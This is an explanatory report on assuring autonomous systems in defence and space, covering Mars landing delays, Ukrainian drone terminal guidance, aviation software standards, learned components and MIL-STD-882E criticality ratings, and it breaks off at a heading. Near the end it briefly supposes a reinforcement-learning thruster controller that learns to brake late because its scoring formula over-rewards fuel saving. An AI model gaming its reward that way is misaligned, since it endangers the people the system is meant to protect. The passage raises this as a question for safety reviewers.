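# Assurance of autonomous systems in defence and space

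## Why defence and space systems must act without help, and what assurance means

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions for a period without a person's input. Armed forces and space agencies build such systems mainly for situations where a person cannot step in fast enough or cannot reach the machine at all. Before anyone launches one, someone has to decide whether to trust it. That decision requires assurance, which is justified confidence, based on evidence, that the system will do what its users intend and avoid unacceptable harm.

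A Mars landing shows why some spacecraft must act without help. NASA's Perseverance rover reached the top of the Martian atmosphere on 18 February 2021 at nearly 20,000 kilometres an hour and landed about seven minutes later. During those minutes, hundreds of critical events had to happen exactly on time. At the time, a radio signal from Mars took more than 11 minutes to reach Earth. According to NASA's *Perseverance Rover's Entry, Descent and Landing Profile* (2021), the rover was already on the ground when the team heard that it had entered the atmosphere.

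That delay changes as the planets move. NASA gives the closest approach as about 35 million miles, which light crosses in roughly 3 minutes. In *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, McBrayer, Chai and Judd calculated a maximum one-way delay of about 22 minutes. Even with Mars at its nearest, a controller who reacted instantly to the first signal of the descent could get a single command to the spacecraft with less than a minute of the landing left.

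The second example comes from Ukraine, where pilots steer small attack drones by watching live video from the drone's camera. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers, which drown out radio signals within about 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses contact with the drone in the last moments of its approach. Ukrainian manufacturers responded with "last-mile" guidance. While the drone is still outside the jammed zone, the pilot finds the target on the video, confirms it and flips a switch. Onboard software then tracks the target and steers the rest of the way. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews, reports success rates of 10 to 20 percent without this guidance and 70 to 80 percent with it. These figures are estimates by soldiers and manufacturers,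 not results from a controlled trial, but several organisations agreed on them.

The Mars spacecraft and the drone both finish their task without human help. The Mars team knew years in advance exactly when help would come too late, and nobody lived at the landing site. But an enemy chooses where the drone loses its link, and the drone carries explosives.

### Why nobody can step in

Distance is the one obstacle that engineering cannot remove, and a relay spacecraft can even lengthen the signal's path. McBrayer and colleagues studied placing one well to the side of the Earth–Sun line, so that signals could get round the Sun, and found that the detour would add about five minutes each way.

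Contact with Mars has gaps. Roughly every 26 months, the Sun comes between Mars and Earth and disturbs or blocks the signal. The length of the gap depends on how close to the Sun a signal in a given radio band can pass and still be usable. McBrayer and colleagues found that the gap averaged about 3 days in the most tolerant case they tabulated, 67 days in the least tolerant, and about 12 days under their working assumption. Orbital motion causes shorter gaps. In one reference plan for a crewed mission, the ship circling Mars would have a line of sight to a landing site in the northern hemisphere for just under 8 hours at a time, then lose it for nearly 17. On Earth, a hill or tall building can likewise block a drone's signal.

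Even when the link works, a person is sometimes too slow. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a student F-16 pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft saw this and called three times over a working radio for the student to recover. An automatic system, introduced on the F-16 less than two years earlier, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

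Systems must also act alone when there are too few people to operate them. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024 and has far fewer soldiers than Russia, so it cannot give every drone a skilled pilot for every minute of flight. Operators of large satellite constellations have a similar but less severe shortage.

An adversary can create several of these conditions, though no one can change the light delay. An attacker can jam signals, strike fast, or send more machines at once than the defenders can attend to. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) describes nights with hundreds of drones over Ukraine. Gaps in contact can occur naturally, but an enemy can also cause them by interfering with the satellites that carry the link.

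This matters for the evidence. Engineers can list the dates of solar gaps decades ahead and rehearse a landing with the exact delay. They have no such table for jamming, and an enemy will jam where it hurts most, which makes a link's average reliability a poor guide to its reliability near the target. (Friendly forces add to the trouble. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces told CSIS that Ukrainian jamming often interferes with Ukrainian drones.)

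Jamming also pushes armies towards more autonomy. *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, says that by mid-2026 Russian jamming had failed to keep pace with Ukrainian drones that home in on targets without a link to an operator. Russia also has drones and missiles that lock on to a target and keep guiding themselves after losing the link, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*.

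### Automation, autonomy and learned components

People use the word "autonomous" loosely. CSIS found that Ukrainian sources often apply it to any machine without a crew. In NASA's rules for crewed spacecraft, it means independence from Earth, whether a person or a computer is flying. Official weapon categories and scales of spacecraft autonomy add further meanings.

The useful distinction for assurance is between automation and autonomy. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory, says that only an autonomous system can respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. One widely used Ukrainian targeting kit has both kinds of function. Its "cruise control" holds altitude, speed and direction while the drone crosses a jammed area, and an engineer can say in advance exactly what it will do. Its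 target lock has to follow a vehicle that may swerve, over ground the designers never saw. The target lock is more valuable to the user and harder to vouch for because it has to handle situations nobody anticipated.

Functions like target tracking usually depend on a learned component, a part of the software whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. Most learned components are neural networks, which turn an input such as a camera image into an output using many adjustable numbers called weights. In training, a program adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. For steering and control, engineers often use reinforcement learning instead. The network repeatedly controls a simulated vehicle, a formula scores the results, and the program adjusts the weights to favour behaviour that scored well. This takes thousands to millions of simulations, according to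 Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*.

Engineers typically freeze a network's weights after training, so it does not drift during a mission and testers can repeat any result by giving it the same input. The networks that control spacecraft are also small, typically two to six layers of 32 to 512 units. But the largest of these have more than a million connections between layers, and no single weight is a rule that a reviewer could read and approve. Repeating a result for one image also does not show how the network will respond to a slightly different one.

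Training also changes what a requirement is. In conventional development, developers break a broad aim down into precise statements, and testers check the product against each one. Dstl points out that with a learned component, the training data express part of the requirement. A developer who trains a component on ten thousand labelled pictures of tanks is requiring it to recognise similar objects, but nobody has written down how similar an object must be to count.

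Problems arise when a component is used in situations that differ from those in its training or testing, a difference called distribution shift. In Ukraine, the enemy causes this shift deliberately with inflatable tanks, false gun positions and new camouflage, and engineers retrain their recognition models on fresh battlefield data to keep up. But each retraining produces a different component, and Dstl advises testing again after every change to data, algorithm or hardware.

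Spacecraft do not usually face enemy decoys, but their engineers have less test and training data to start with. Ireland notes in *Improving the utilisation of satellites for data capture* that nobody can test a space system in a fully representative environment before launch, and that images for training its networks are scarce. Engineers use simulation instead, which introduces its own shift between training and operating conditions. A controller that performs well in a simplified model may fail on real hardware because the model left out sensor noise or motor limits.

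### Verification, validation, assurance and certification

Four terms for checking a system recur throughout the field, and even engineers mix them up. One example of a system to check is a computer-controlled aircraft that flies in formation and must never come within 30 metres of the lead aircraft.

Verification is checking that a system meets its stated requirements. Here, that means showing by test or analysis that the gap never falls below 30 metres. Validation is checking that the requirements are the right ones. A validator would object to a rule about distance alone, because an aircraft 31 metres away and closing fast obeys the rule but is about to break it. Certification is an authority's formal finding that a system conforms to set criteria, as when a regulator approves the aircraft against a published standard.

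Assurance is the broadest of the four. For the formation aircraft, it would include the test results, the certificate, the design records, the known weaknesses and an argument from all of these that the aircraft is safe enough for this use. Engineers call such an argument a safety case, and it does not guarantee that the aircraft is safe. Dstl adds that assessors should try to make the system misbehave, and that if they find no problems, they probably have not looked hard enough. A certificate does not always justify confidence either, because a system may satisfy every criterion in a standard whose writers never considered its main danger.

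### How much loss is acceptable

Engineers express risk as a combination of severity (how bad a failure would be) and probability. In civil aviation, probability is usually stated per flight hour. The benchmark for the worst failures is "extremely improbable", which means one in a billion flight hours. The benchmark is this strict because fleets fly so many hours. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates 3 million hours annually. It would have three failures a year at a rate of one per million hours, but only about one every three centuries at a rate of one per billion.

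Hourly failure rates suit machines that do the same thing all day. A lander makes its dangerous descent once, in seven minutes, so a probability of failure per mission makes more sense. If a lander had a 1 in 100 chance of crashing, its failure rate during the descent would be nearly one in ten per hour. That would be far too high for an airliner, but a mission planner would learn nothing from it beyond the original 1 in 100.

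How much risk is tolerable depends on who bears the loss. When an uncrewed probe fails, its owners lose money and years of work, and a failure in Earth orbit may also leave debris that endangers other satellites. The owners can accept a fair chance of such a failure. They can also often keep a craft safe by leaving it idle. For example, when the Sun interrupts communication with Mars, controllers put robots there into a planned safe mode, a minimal state in which the craft waits for instructions.

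The standard is stricter for spacecraft with people on board, because a crew cannot wait in the same way. Under NASA's requirement *HR-39*, a crewed spacecraft must be able to keep running every function whose loss would be catastrophic, without help from Earth. The guidance extends this to cases where the crew is absent or incapacitated, so engineers may not count on the crew as the backup.

With weapons, the priorities are reversed. The machine is expendable, and the guidance module on a Ukrainian attack drone may cost as little as $50. The people at risk are outside the machine and never agreed to the risk. A success rate of 70 to 80 percent is excellent for the army using the drone, but what matters to people living nearby is what the other two or three drones in every ten do.

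On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the wreckage killed three civilians, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). Ukrainian investigators who examined the remains believe that artificial intelligence had chosen the final target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes the deaths as the first that Ukraine has documented from such a system. The attribution comes from one side in a war, and wreckage is limited evidence of what software did in flight, but the civilians died whether or not the attribution is correct. An armed drone may do its worst harm when it misses its target, unlike a space probe that misses its landing site and hits a rock.

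Accounts of the war in Ukraine also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Kostiuk and colleagues wrote that human operators kept control over lethal decisions. By October, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reported a warning from President Zelenskyy that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as the following year.

### The missing person and the trust gap

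Much of ordinary safety practice relies on a person to notice a failure and correct it. An airline pilot can disconnect a faulty autopilot, and a satellite controller who sees a battery overheating can switch equipment off. Designers rely on such people more than their documents show, because a competent person also deals with problems that nobody listed. When that person is missing or late, the system loses its last safeguard. Designers then have to work out beforehand what the person would have needed to handle, build the machine to handle it, and produce evidence that it works.

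Evidence of that kind is hard to get without using the system, and few owners will risk a valuable spacecraft on a controller that lacks it. Hobbs and colleagues call this the "trust gap", in which nobody trusts a system enough to do the extensive testing that would justify trusting it. Spacecraft engineers have begun to work around this by starting with functions whose failure they can tolerate. Early experiments let a neural network control only which way a satellite points, because a pointing mistake may lose some power or radio contact, while a mistake in steering the satellite's path could cause a collision.

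Armies at war often learn by using a system instead. That produces evidence fast, but the early failures also harm people near the target. Waiting can do harm too, in Dstl's view, because a system that comes into use too late is a missed opportunity, and in a war or a rescue people can die as a result.

No single kind of evidence is enough to assure an autonomous system. Developers can offer records of how they built the system, statistics from tests, mathematical proofs about its behaviour, and trials that run from simulation to flight. They can also present the results of deliberate attacks on the system and add monitors that act while it operates. Where people still supervise the system, experiments can measure how well they do it. Once the system is in service, its operating records and accidents also provide evidence.

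## Evidence from the development process: civil aviation standards

Civil aviation regulators judge software mainly by how it was developed, an approach called development assurance. They do so because no flight test programme could run long enough to confirm the benchmark of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Software fails because of mistakes in specification, design or coding, not because it wears out, and a developer who reviews, records and tests every step should leave fewer of those mistakes behind.

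Four documents set out the development process for airliners. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes ARP4761A on safety assessment and ARP4754B on the development of aircraft and their systems. RTCA, an American avionics standards body, publishes DO-178C for software and DO-254 for complex electronics such as programmable chips.

A camera-based landing aid is a convenient example to trace through all four. A camera in the nose photographs the ground ahead, software calculates the runway's position relative to the aircraft, and the autopilot uses that position to steer until touchdown.

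### From a hazard to a list of objectives

Under ARP4761A, engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment. They list the ways the function can fail, without yet considering the causes, and rate each failure's effect on the aircraft, its crew and its passengers. For example, the landing aid might go blank, in which case the pilots notice and climb away. It might also report the runway 40 metres left of its true position and give no warning. In fog, with the autopilot flying to touchdown, that error could destroy the aircraft.

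The rating sets both a probability target and a development assurance level, a grade from A to E for how rigorous the development must be.

| Worst effect of the failure | Target: less than one per | Level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 billion flight hours | A | 71 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | 10 million flight hours | B | 69 |
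| Major: a significant loss of safety margin or a much busier crew | 100,000 flight hours | C | 62 |
| Minor: a slight loss of safety margin | 1,000 flight hours | D | 26 |
| No effect on safety | no target | E | 0 |

Under ARP4754B, engineers then allocate levels to the parts of the system. An undetected wrong position in fog is catastrophic, so the function gets level A. If the aircraft also carries an independent radio landing receiver, and both systems would have to fail to cause harm, the engineers may develop both to level B, or one to level A and the other to level C.

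The probability targets apply to hardware. If a sensor and its independent spare each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, and engineers can combine such figures for the whole system. They have no comparable figure for software, so they assign software a level instead. DO-178C warns against reading this level as a failure rate.

The software team therefore receives an assurance level, which determines the objectives it must meet. Level A has 71 objectives, and someone other than the author of the work has to check 30 of them. Level D has 26, and the regulator does not require evidence that anyone reviewed the code. DO-254 applies a similar scheme to the chip that processes the camera images.

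Much of the work is tracing requirements to code and tests. The team might start from a requirement that the aid withdraw its guidance within half a second of losing sight of the runway. They break this down into requirements detailed enough for a programmer to code from directly, and record which lines of code and which tests belong to each. A reviewer can then follow the links downwards to find requirements that nobody implemented, or upwards to find code that doesn't trace to any requirement.

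### A worked example of coverage

Developers write their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. At level C, they must show that the tests ran every statement. At level B, they must also show that every decision evaluated to both true and false. At level A, they need modified condition/decision coverage, which requires showing that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

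Suppose the landing aid may continue the descent only if it sees the runway and has a valid height from either the radio altimeter or the satellite receiver. That decision has three conditions, so there are eight possible combinations. Four tests are enough:

| Test | Runway seen | Altimeter valid | Satellite height valid | Continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
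| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the aid detects the runway, tests 1 and 3 only in the altimeter condition, and tests 3 and 4 only in the satellite receiver condition. In each pair, the outcome changes.

If the programmer typed "and" where the requirement had "or", the code would require both heights. Testing only "everything valid" and "nothing valid" would produce both outcomes of the decision, which satisfies level B, but would miss the mistake. Test 1 catches it because the faulty code stops the descent. The reduction in tests also grows with the number of conditions. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, but as few as 11 tests can be enough.

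### Where a learned component breaks the chain

Suppose the developers replace the runway-finding software with a neural network trained on labelled photographs. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, includes a visual landing guidance system among the worked examples in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. The hazard assessment does not change, because it concerns the effects of the function failing, however the function is implemented. The engineers can still write a requirement for the accuracy of the reported position, but they run into difficulty at the next step down.

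At this stage a programmer would need detailed requirements to code from, but a training program sets a neural network's weights, and nobody has written a requirement for any of them. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, three engineers from the aircraft industry, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people cannot interpret the weights, which limits any direct link between requirement and implementation. The check from implementation back to requirements also fails, because every weight is equally unexplained, whereas a reviewer who finds unexplained code in an ordinary program can ask what it is for.

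Coverage is still easy to measure, but it no longer means much. The program that runs a network is short. For each unit, it typically multiplies the inputs by the weights, adds the results and replaces a negative sum with zero. Processing one photograph executes every line, and because some sums are positive and others negative, it also tests both outcomes of the program's main decision. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test can therefore give 100 percent coverage. Coverage would still be 100 percent if the developers replaced every weight with a random number, even though the aid could no longer find a runway.

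The training photographs serve as the missing requirements, as Dstl noted, which makes omissions hard to see. A reviewer reading a written specification may notice that it has no entry for snow, but to find out that 100,000 photographs include no snow-covered runway, someone has to think of snow first and then search for it.

Failures of a learned component are also systematic, although its test results make them look random. Suppose the network misplaces the runway in one photograph in 1,000, and the designers make the aid wait for three consecutive photographs before it acts. Three consecutive errors would occur once in a billion sequences only if the errors were independent. They are not independent, because a condition that misleads the network, such as low sun on a wet runway, lasts for the whole approach. A second copy of the network would make the same mistake on the same photograph.

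Ordinary software also repeats its mistakes, but engineers have never had a failure rate for it to put into their calculations. A network has an error rate from testing, which looks like a sensor's failure rate, so people may be tempted to multiply it in the same way.

Another break occurs at installation. Developers train a network on powerful computers, often with software that is unsuitable for an aircraft, and then convert it to run on a small onboard processor. The conversion can change the network's outputs slightly, so even thorough tests of the trained network do not exactly cover the version installed on the aircraft.

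### Where the pilot enters the calculation

These problems arise whether or not anyone is in the cockpit. A pilot's presence matters much earlier, when engineers rate how severe a failure is.

Suppose the landing aid reports the runway 40 metres to the left in clear weather. A pilot who is watching sees the real runway and takes over, so the engineers might rate the failure as major. The software is then assigned level C, with a target of at most one such failure per 100,000 flight hours, and tests need only run every statement in the code. If nobody is watching, the same error can cause the aircraft to crash. The failure is then catastrophic, so the software level rises to A and the target becomes 10,000 times stricter.

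The software team sees only the letter. A supplier could therefore offer the level C unit for an aircraft without a pilot, along with complete and truthful development records, and those records would rest on a person who is no longer there. (Taking people off the aircraft can also lower the rating, because there is nobody on board to hurt. Much then depends on who is underneath.)

Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, deliberately relied on the pilot's presence to get a neural network through the approval process. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests efficient altitudes, using a small network in place of a heavier computation. The function received level D because it only advises the pilot, who always makes the decision. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, describe how the company gave the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) details of the network's design,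 training data and test results, and how the two agreed on a way to show compliance. This sets a precedent, but for a function whose worst mistake is a poor suggestion to a pilot.

Engineers can also overestimate how well pilots will respond to a failure. Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS, a function on the 737 MAX that automatically pushes the nose down, as "major" in normal flight. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it quickly. Two crews, one in 2018 and one in 2019, did not, and 346 people died. In a 2026 overview of its approach, EASA tells other regulators that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that they should ask whether the human can realistically perform the expected role in abnormal conditions.

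### Attempts at repair

SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation standards, formed a joint committee on artificial intelligence in 2019. Its statement of concerns, published by SAE International as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), compares existing standards with the way developers build learned components. The committee concluded that traditional methods could not give enough confidence by themselves. Besides the breaks already described, it worried about how conventional equipment should handle an input that has a statistical uncertainty.

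The committee has since been drafting a standard to fill the gap, which EUROCAE numbers ED-324 and SAE numbers ARP6983. It adds a layer between the system and its software, called the machine learning constituent. This is the trained model, or several of them, together with the data processing they need. For the landing aid, the work would go roughly as follows:

1. The engineers write requirements for the constituent, including the weather, light and runway types in which it has to work.
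2. They collect, label and check photographs, and divide them into sets for training, for tuning and for a final test.
3. They choose a network design and train it.
4. They check the trained network against the requirements, using photographs it has not met before.
5. They convert it for the aircraft's computer and show that it still performs as it did after training.

DO-178C then applies unchanged to the code, and DO-254 to the chip. Engineers draw the traditional process as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests up the other. The machine-learning steps add a second V, so they call the new process W-shaped.

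This partly restores traceability. An investigator could start from the network on a particular aircraft and work back to the training run and photographs that produced it, but would still have no written reason for any individual weight.

EASA's guidance uses the same life cycle and calls it "learning assurance". The aim is to show, with adequate confidence, that the developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the component meets its requirements, copes with disturbances and performs well on data it has not seen. One objective is a numerical limit on how much worse the network may perform on new data than on its training data. EASA concedes that for some of the harder objectives there is no agreed way yet to show compliance at the highest levels. It therefore does not accept learned components at level A or B for now, and it does not allow developers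 to lower the level of items within a learned component.

The draft standard also goes no higher than level C. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides the committee showed to the FAA, presents the cap as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. The committee has not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B. A learned version of the landing aid could therefore qualify for use in clear weather with a pilot watching, but would have no route to approval for use in fog.

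ED-324's publication date keeps slipping. In mid-2025 EUROCAE's target was 31 December 2025. By August the committee had about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot to work through and was aiming for June 2026. A later version of EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and the next meeting on 7 December 2026. The title has also softened, from "process standard" when EUROCAE put the draft out for comment in 2025 to "considerations" now.

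The delay matters to EASA, which wanted the standard in time for its own rules. In November 2025, it responded to the EU's AI Act by publishing its first proposed regulations on AI, which contain general standards for systems that assist people or work alongside them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had still not published its responses in September. A second proposal will adapt the general standards to particular areas of aviation. Meanwhile, EASA applies its guidance to individual projects through special conditions.

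The FAA started from applications instead of general rules. Under its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, applicants use the existing process wherever it works and settle the rest with the FAA case by case, as Collins did. They start with low-risk functions, and the FAA will write broader guidance from what it learns.

### What the repairs leave out

Both regulators have started with components that stop learning before they enter service. The FAA distinguishes "learned" systems, whose weights stay fixed, from "learning" systems, which keep adapting, and its first approvals will cover only learned systems. The committee's draft has the same restriction. This should have little effect on most military and space systems, since their engineers usually freeze the weights anyway. However, the engineers do retrain systems between missions, and *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a paper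 from the University of the Witwatersrand, finds that practical guidance for after a system enters service is still vague.

The omission of reinforcement learning is more serious. The draft standard covers only supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples labelled with the right answers. That suits a system that finds runways in camera images, but the standard excludes the reinforcement learning that engineers often use for spacecraft control. Reinforcement learning has no right answers to label, and the quality of the simulator and the scoring formula matters more than any collection of examples. The committee has left reinforcement learning to a second issue of the standard, and EUROCAE expects an analysis of the gaps in June 2027.

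The first issue also omits information security and human factors. A standard for airliners can perhaps leave security to later documents, but military users cannot wait for them because an enemy will look for inputs that mislead the network.

The committee's draft applies to uncrewed aircraft, but its cap at level C excludes many of the functions that become critical when no pilot is on board. EASA's first proposed regulations leave out systems that act on their own authority. Its newest draft guidance, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June, covers both reinforcement learning and operations where the human is remote or absent, but it is not binding.

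According to an unsigned blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), EASA proposes "delegated oversight", in which an independent system does the monitoring that a person would have done. If that is right, developers would have to prove less about the monitored system and more about the one overseeing it. This could help if the overseeing system is simple enough to build from written requirements at level A. The standard ASTM F3269 develops this idea for monitors that override an unproven controller.

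### Whether a good process makes software safe

All these repairs assume that the original process works, and engineers disagree about how well anyone has shown that.

Airliners have flown with critical software for decades, and no public accident report attributes a fatal airliner crash to certified software that departed from its requirements. The development process plausibly contributes to this strong record, because independent reviewers find mistakes that authors overlook, tracing exposes forgotten requirements, and measuring coverage exposes untested code, as in the mistyped "or" example.

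Nobody has built the same critical system at level A and at level D and compared how often each failed in flight. The companies that write level A software also employ experienced teams, change their designs slowly, install backups and investigate incidents, and any of these might explain much of its safety record. The objectives are only loosely connected to the safety targets. From level B to level A, the target becomes a hundred times stricter, while the number of objectives rises from 69 to 71 and the number needing an independent check rises from 18 to 30. No experiment has shown that these additions make software a hundred times safer, though they may well be worthwhile.

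The failures that do occur tend to start in the requirements. In 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down twice over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. A faulty sensor unit had sent short bursts of wrong data, which the flight control computers handled as specified. The designers had not foreseen that pattern of errors, so even a flawless process for turning the requirements into code would have reproduced the flaw.

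The good record belongs to software that people wrote from explicit requirements, and it is strongest on the step from requirements to code. A trained network lacks that step, which counts heavily against carrying the record over to learned components. Learning assurance may be an adequate replacement, but it does not yet have decades of use in flight to support it.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report a related objection from the FAA, which thinks the committee's draft concentrates too much on how developers work and too little on the finished component. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the trained model and to show that the installed system meets them. These properties include the model's expected error, how far its output shifts when the input changes slightly, and whether the data cover every valid input. For the landing aid, the FAA would want to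 know how many metres the runway's reported position shifts when a few raindrops land on the lens, however good the training records are.

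## How military and space safety standards treat software that acts alone

Civil aviation engineers consider the pilot's ability to respond when they rate how bad a failure would be, and the software team then sees only the resulting letter grade. American military engineers grade software separately for the harm it could help cause and for how much chance anyone has to intervene.

Military and space safety standards take their method from the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012). For hardware, they combine severity with probability, much as civil aviation does. For software, they replace probability with the degree of control the software has, because most military software serves a single application and has no failure history from which to estimate a rate.

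### Five degrees of control

Each piece of software receives one of five control categories:

| Software control category | What the software does | Chance to prevent the accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment | Nobody and nothing can detect the fault and intervene in time |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, or displays a warning on which an operator must act at once | Independent safety mechanisms, or the operator, have time to act |
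| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions | Several independent safeguards cover each hazard |
| 4. Influential | Gives an operator safety-related information | The operator need not act to avoid an accident |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous equipment nor supplies safety information | Not needed |

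The standard categorises software by whether and how a "control entity" could intervene, a term that leaves room for a second computer as well as a person. The categories take no account of how predictable the software is. A timer that fires explosive bolts at a fixed second counts as autonomous if nothing can stop it, even though an engineer can predict exactly what it will do. A neural network that labels vehicles on a commander's screen may count only as "influential", although it is much harder to vouch for.

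Engineers then cross the category with the severity of the worst accident to which the software could contribute. In the 2012 edition, "catastrophic" means a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. The result is a software criticality index from 1 to 5:

| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
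| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigour, meaning the minimum work the team must do. At index 1, the team analyses the requirements, architecture, design and code, and runs in-depth safety tests. At index 2 it may skip the code analysis, and at index 3 it may also skip the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires no analysis or testing.

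### A thruster beside a crewed station

Suppose an uncrewed servicing craft hovers 2 metres from a crewed space station, with software controlling its thrusters. The hazard is an unwanted firing towards the station. If the thrusters accelerate the craft at 0.1 metres per second squared, it crosses the gap in √(2 × 2 / 0.1), or about 6 seconds. That leaves a crew member very little time to notice the movement, understand it and send a stop command. The collision could breach the hull and kill the crew. (In 1997 a Progress cargo ship holed a module of the Mir station while a cosmonaut was steering it by remote control.)

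The severity is catastrophic and the category is autonomous, so the index is 1. For this craft, the work might include:

- **Requirements:** checking that some requirement forbids thrust towards the station at close range, and that its limits are right.
- **Architecture:** checking whether one fault could disable both the position sensor and the valve that cuts off the thrusters.
- **Design:** working out what the software does if the sensor keeps sending an old position.
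- **Code:** looking for mistakes such as a reversed sign, which would turn a braking command into an accelerating one.
- **Safety tests:** feeding the software false positions and simulated stuck valves, and checking that it stops or retreats.

The military services publish more detailed task lists in the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018).

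If the designers moved the hovering point to 200 metres, an unwanted firing would take about 63 seconds to cause a collision, and a separate computer with its own sensor could detect the firing and push the craft away. The software would become semi-autonomous and the station would be much safer, but the index would still be 1 because the worst accident would still be catastrophic. To reach index 2, the designers would have to require a crew member or another system to complete every firing command, and provide redundant, independent safeguards.

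The standard ranks five kinds of remedy for a hazard by effectiveness. A team should first try to remove the hazard altogether, for example by choosing thrusters too weak to do damage. The next options, in order, are design changes that reduce the risk, engineered safety devices, warnings, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. The two least effective kinds depend on people, so a craft that has to act alone cannot use them.

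A programme can go ahead without the index 1 work, but the team must then record a high risk, and the programme manager must either pay for the missing analysis or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk. Under Pentagon policy, the service's top acquisition official must sign off on a high risk, and the future users must agree. MIL-STD-882E is thus a way to inform a responsible official of the risk he or she is taking. It does not lead to a certificate, and passing it does not replace the separate review of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09.

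### Rigour for code that nobody wrote

If the developers replace the thruster software with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, the index stays at 1 and the required work stays the same. The team can still analyse the requirements and the architecture, but the code is now a short program that multiplies and adds, with no line that decides when to fire. As with test coverage in civil aviation, the team could complete the analysis correctly and learn almost nothing about the network's behaviour.

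This gives teams an incentive to carry out even a useless code analysis, because skipping the analysis means recording a high risk, while doing it badly still completes the task and nothing in the scheme automatically raises the risk. A conscientious safety engineer would report the problem anyway, but would have to rely on their own judgement without the support the tables were meant to provide.

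In January 2021 the Air Force drafted MIL-STD-882F as a successor to MIL-STD-882E. Its cover letter, quoted in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023), described the existing guidance on machine learning as "woefully lacking". The draft included a separate criticality matrix and index for AI, but both were unfinished.

The draft never became a standard. In February 2021 officials decided to set up a joint working group instead (DeLuca and Vega, *MIL-STD-882E*, 2024). By October 2024 the group had listed 62 gaps in MIL-STD-882E but had not decided whether to revise it or replace some or all of it with a standard from outside government. The only amendment, "Change 1" (US Department of Defense, *Standard Practice System Safety*, 2023), came out in September 2023 and dealt with harm to civilians. Two years later, the department's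 *System Safety Engineering* page still listed an update to the standard as work in progress.

Guidance on AI has come from other sources. *Workforce Development* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), presented at the same 2024 conference, describes an online course that teaches military safety engineers to use a criticality index for machine learning and to check evidence that developers have completed AI-specific tasks. A more advanced course was still in preparation. Green also describes fourteen tasks by Bruce Nagy, a Navy engineer, which run from requirements through the design of the learning algorithm to testing. Each task consists of questions for the developers. For the thruster network, useful questions would be whether the training simulations included a stuck valve and whether the scoring formula rewarded saving fuel so heavily that the network learned to brake late.

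The US Department of Defense's *TE of AIES Guidebook* (February 2025) warns that military systems change configuration so quickly that evaluators struggle to generalise from any one test. It recommends involving testers from the start of development and supplementing tests with mathematical methods. These recommendations are sensible, but a contract that cites only MIL-STD-882E does not oblige a supplier to follow them. People who had to approve software noticed the lack of firm rules. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), a presentation on US Army aviation, describes the policies and regulations as "lacking detailed guidance".

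### Certifying a military aircraft

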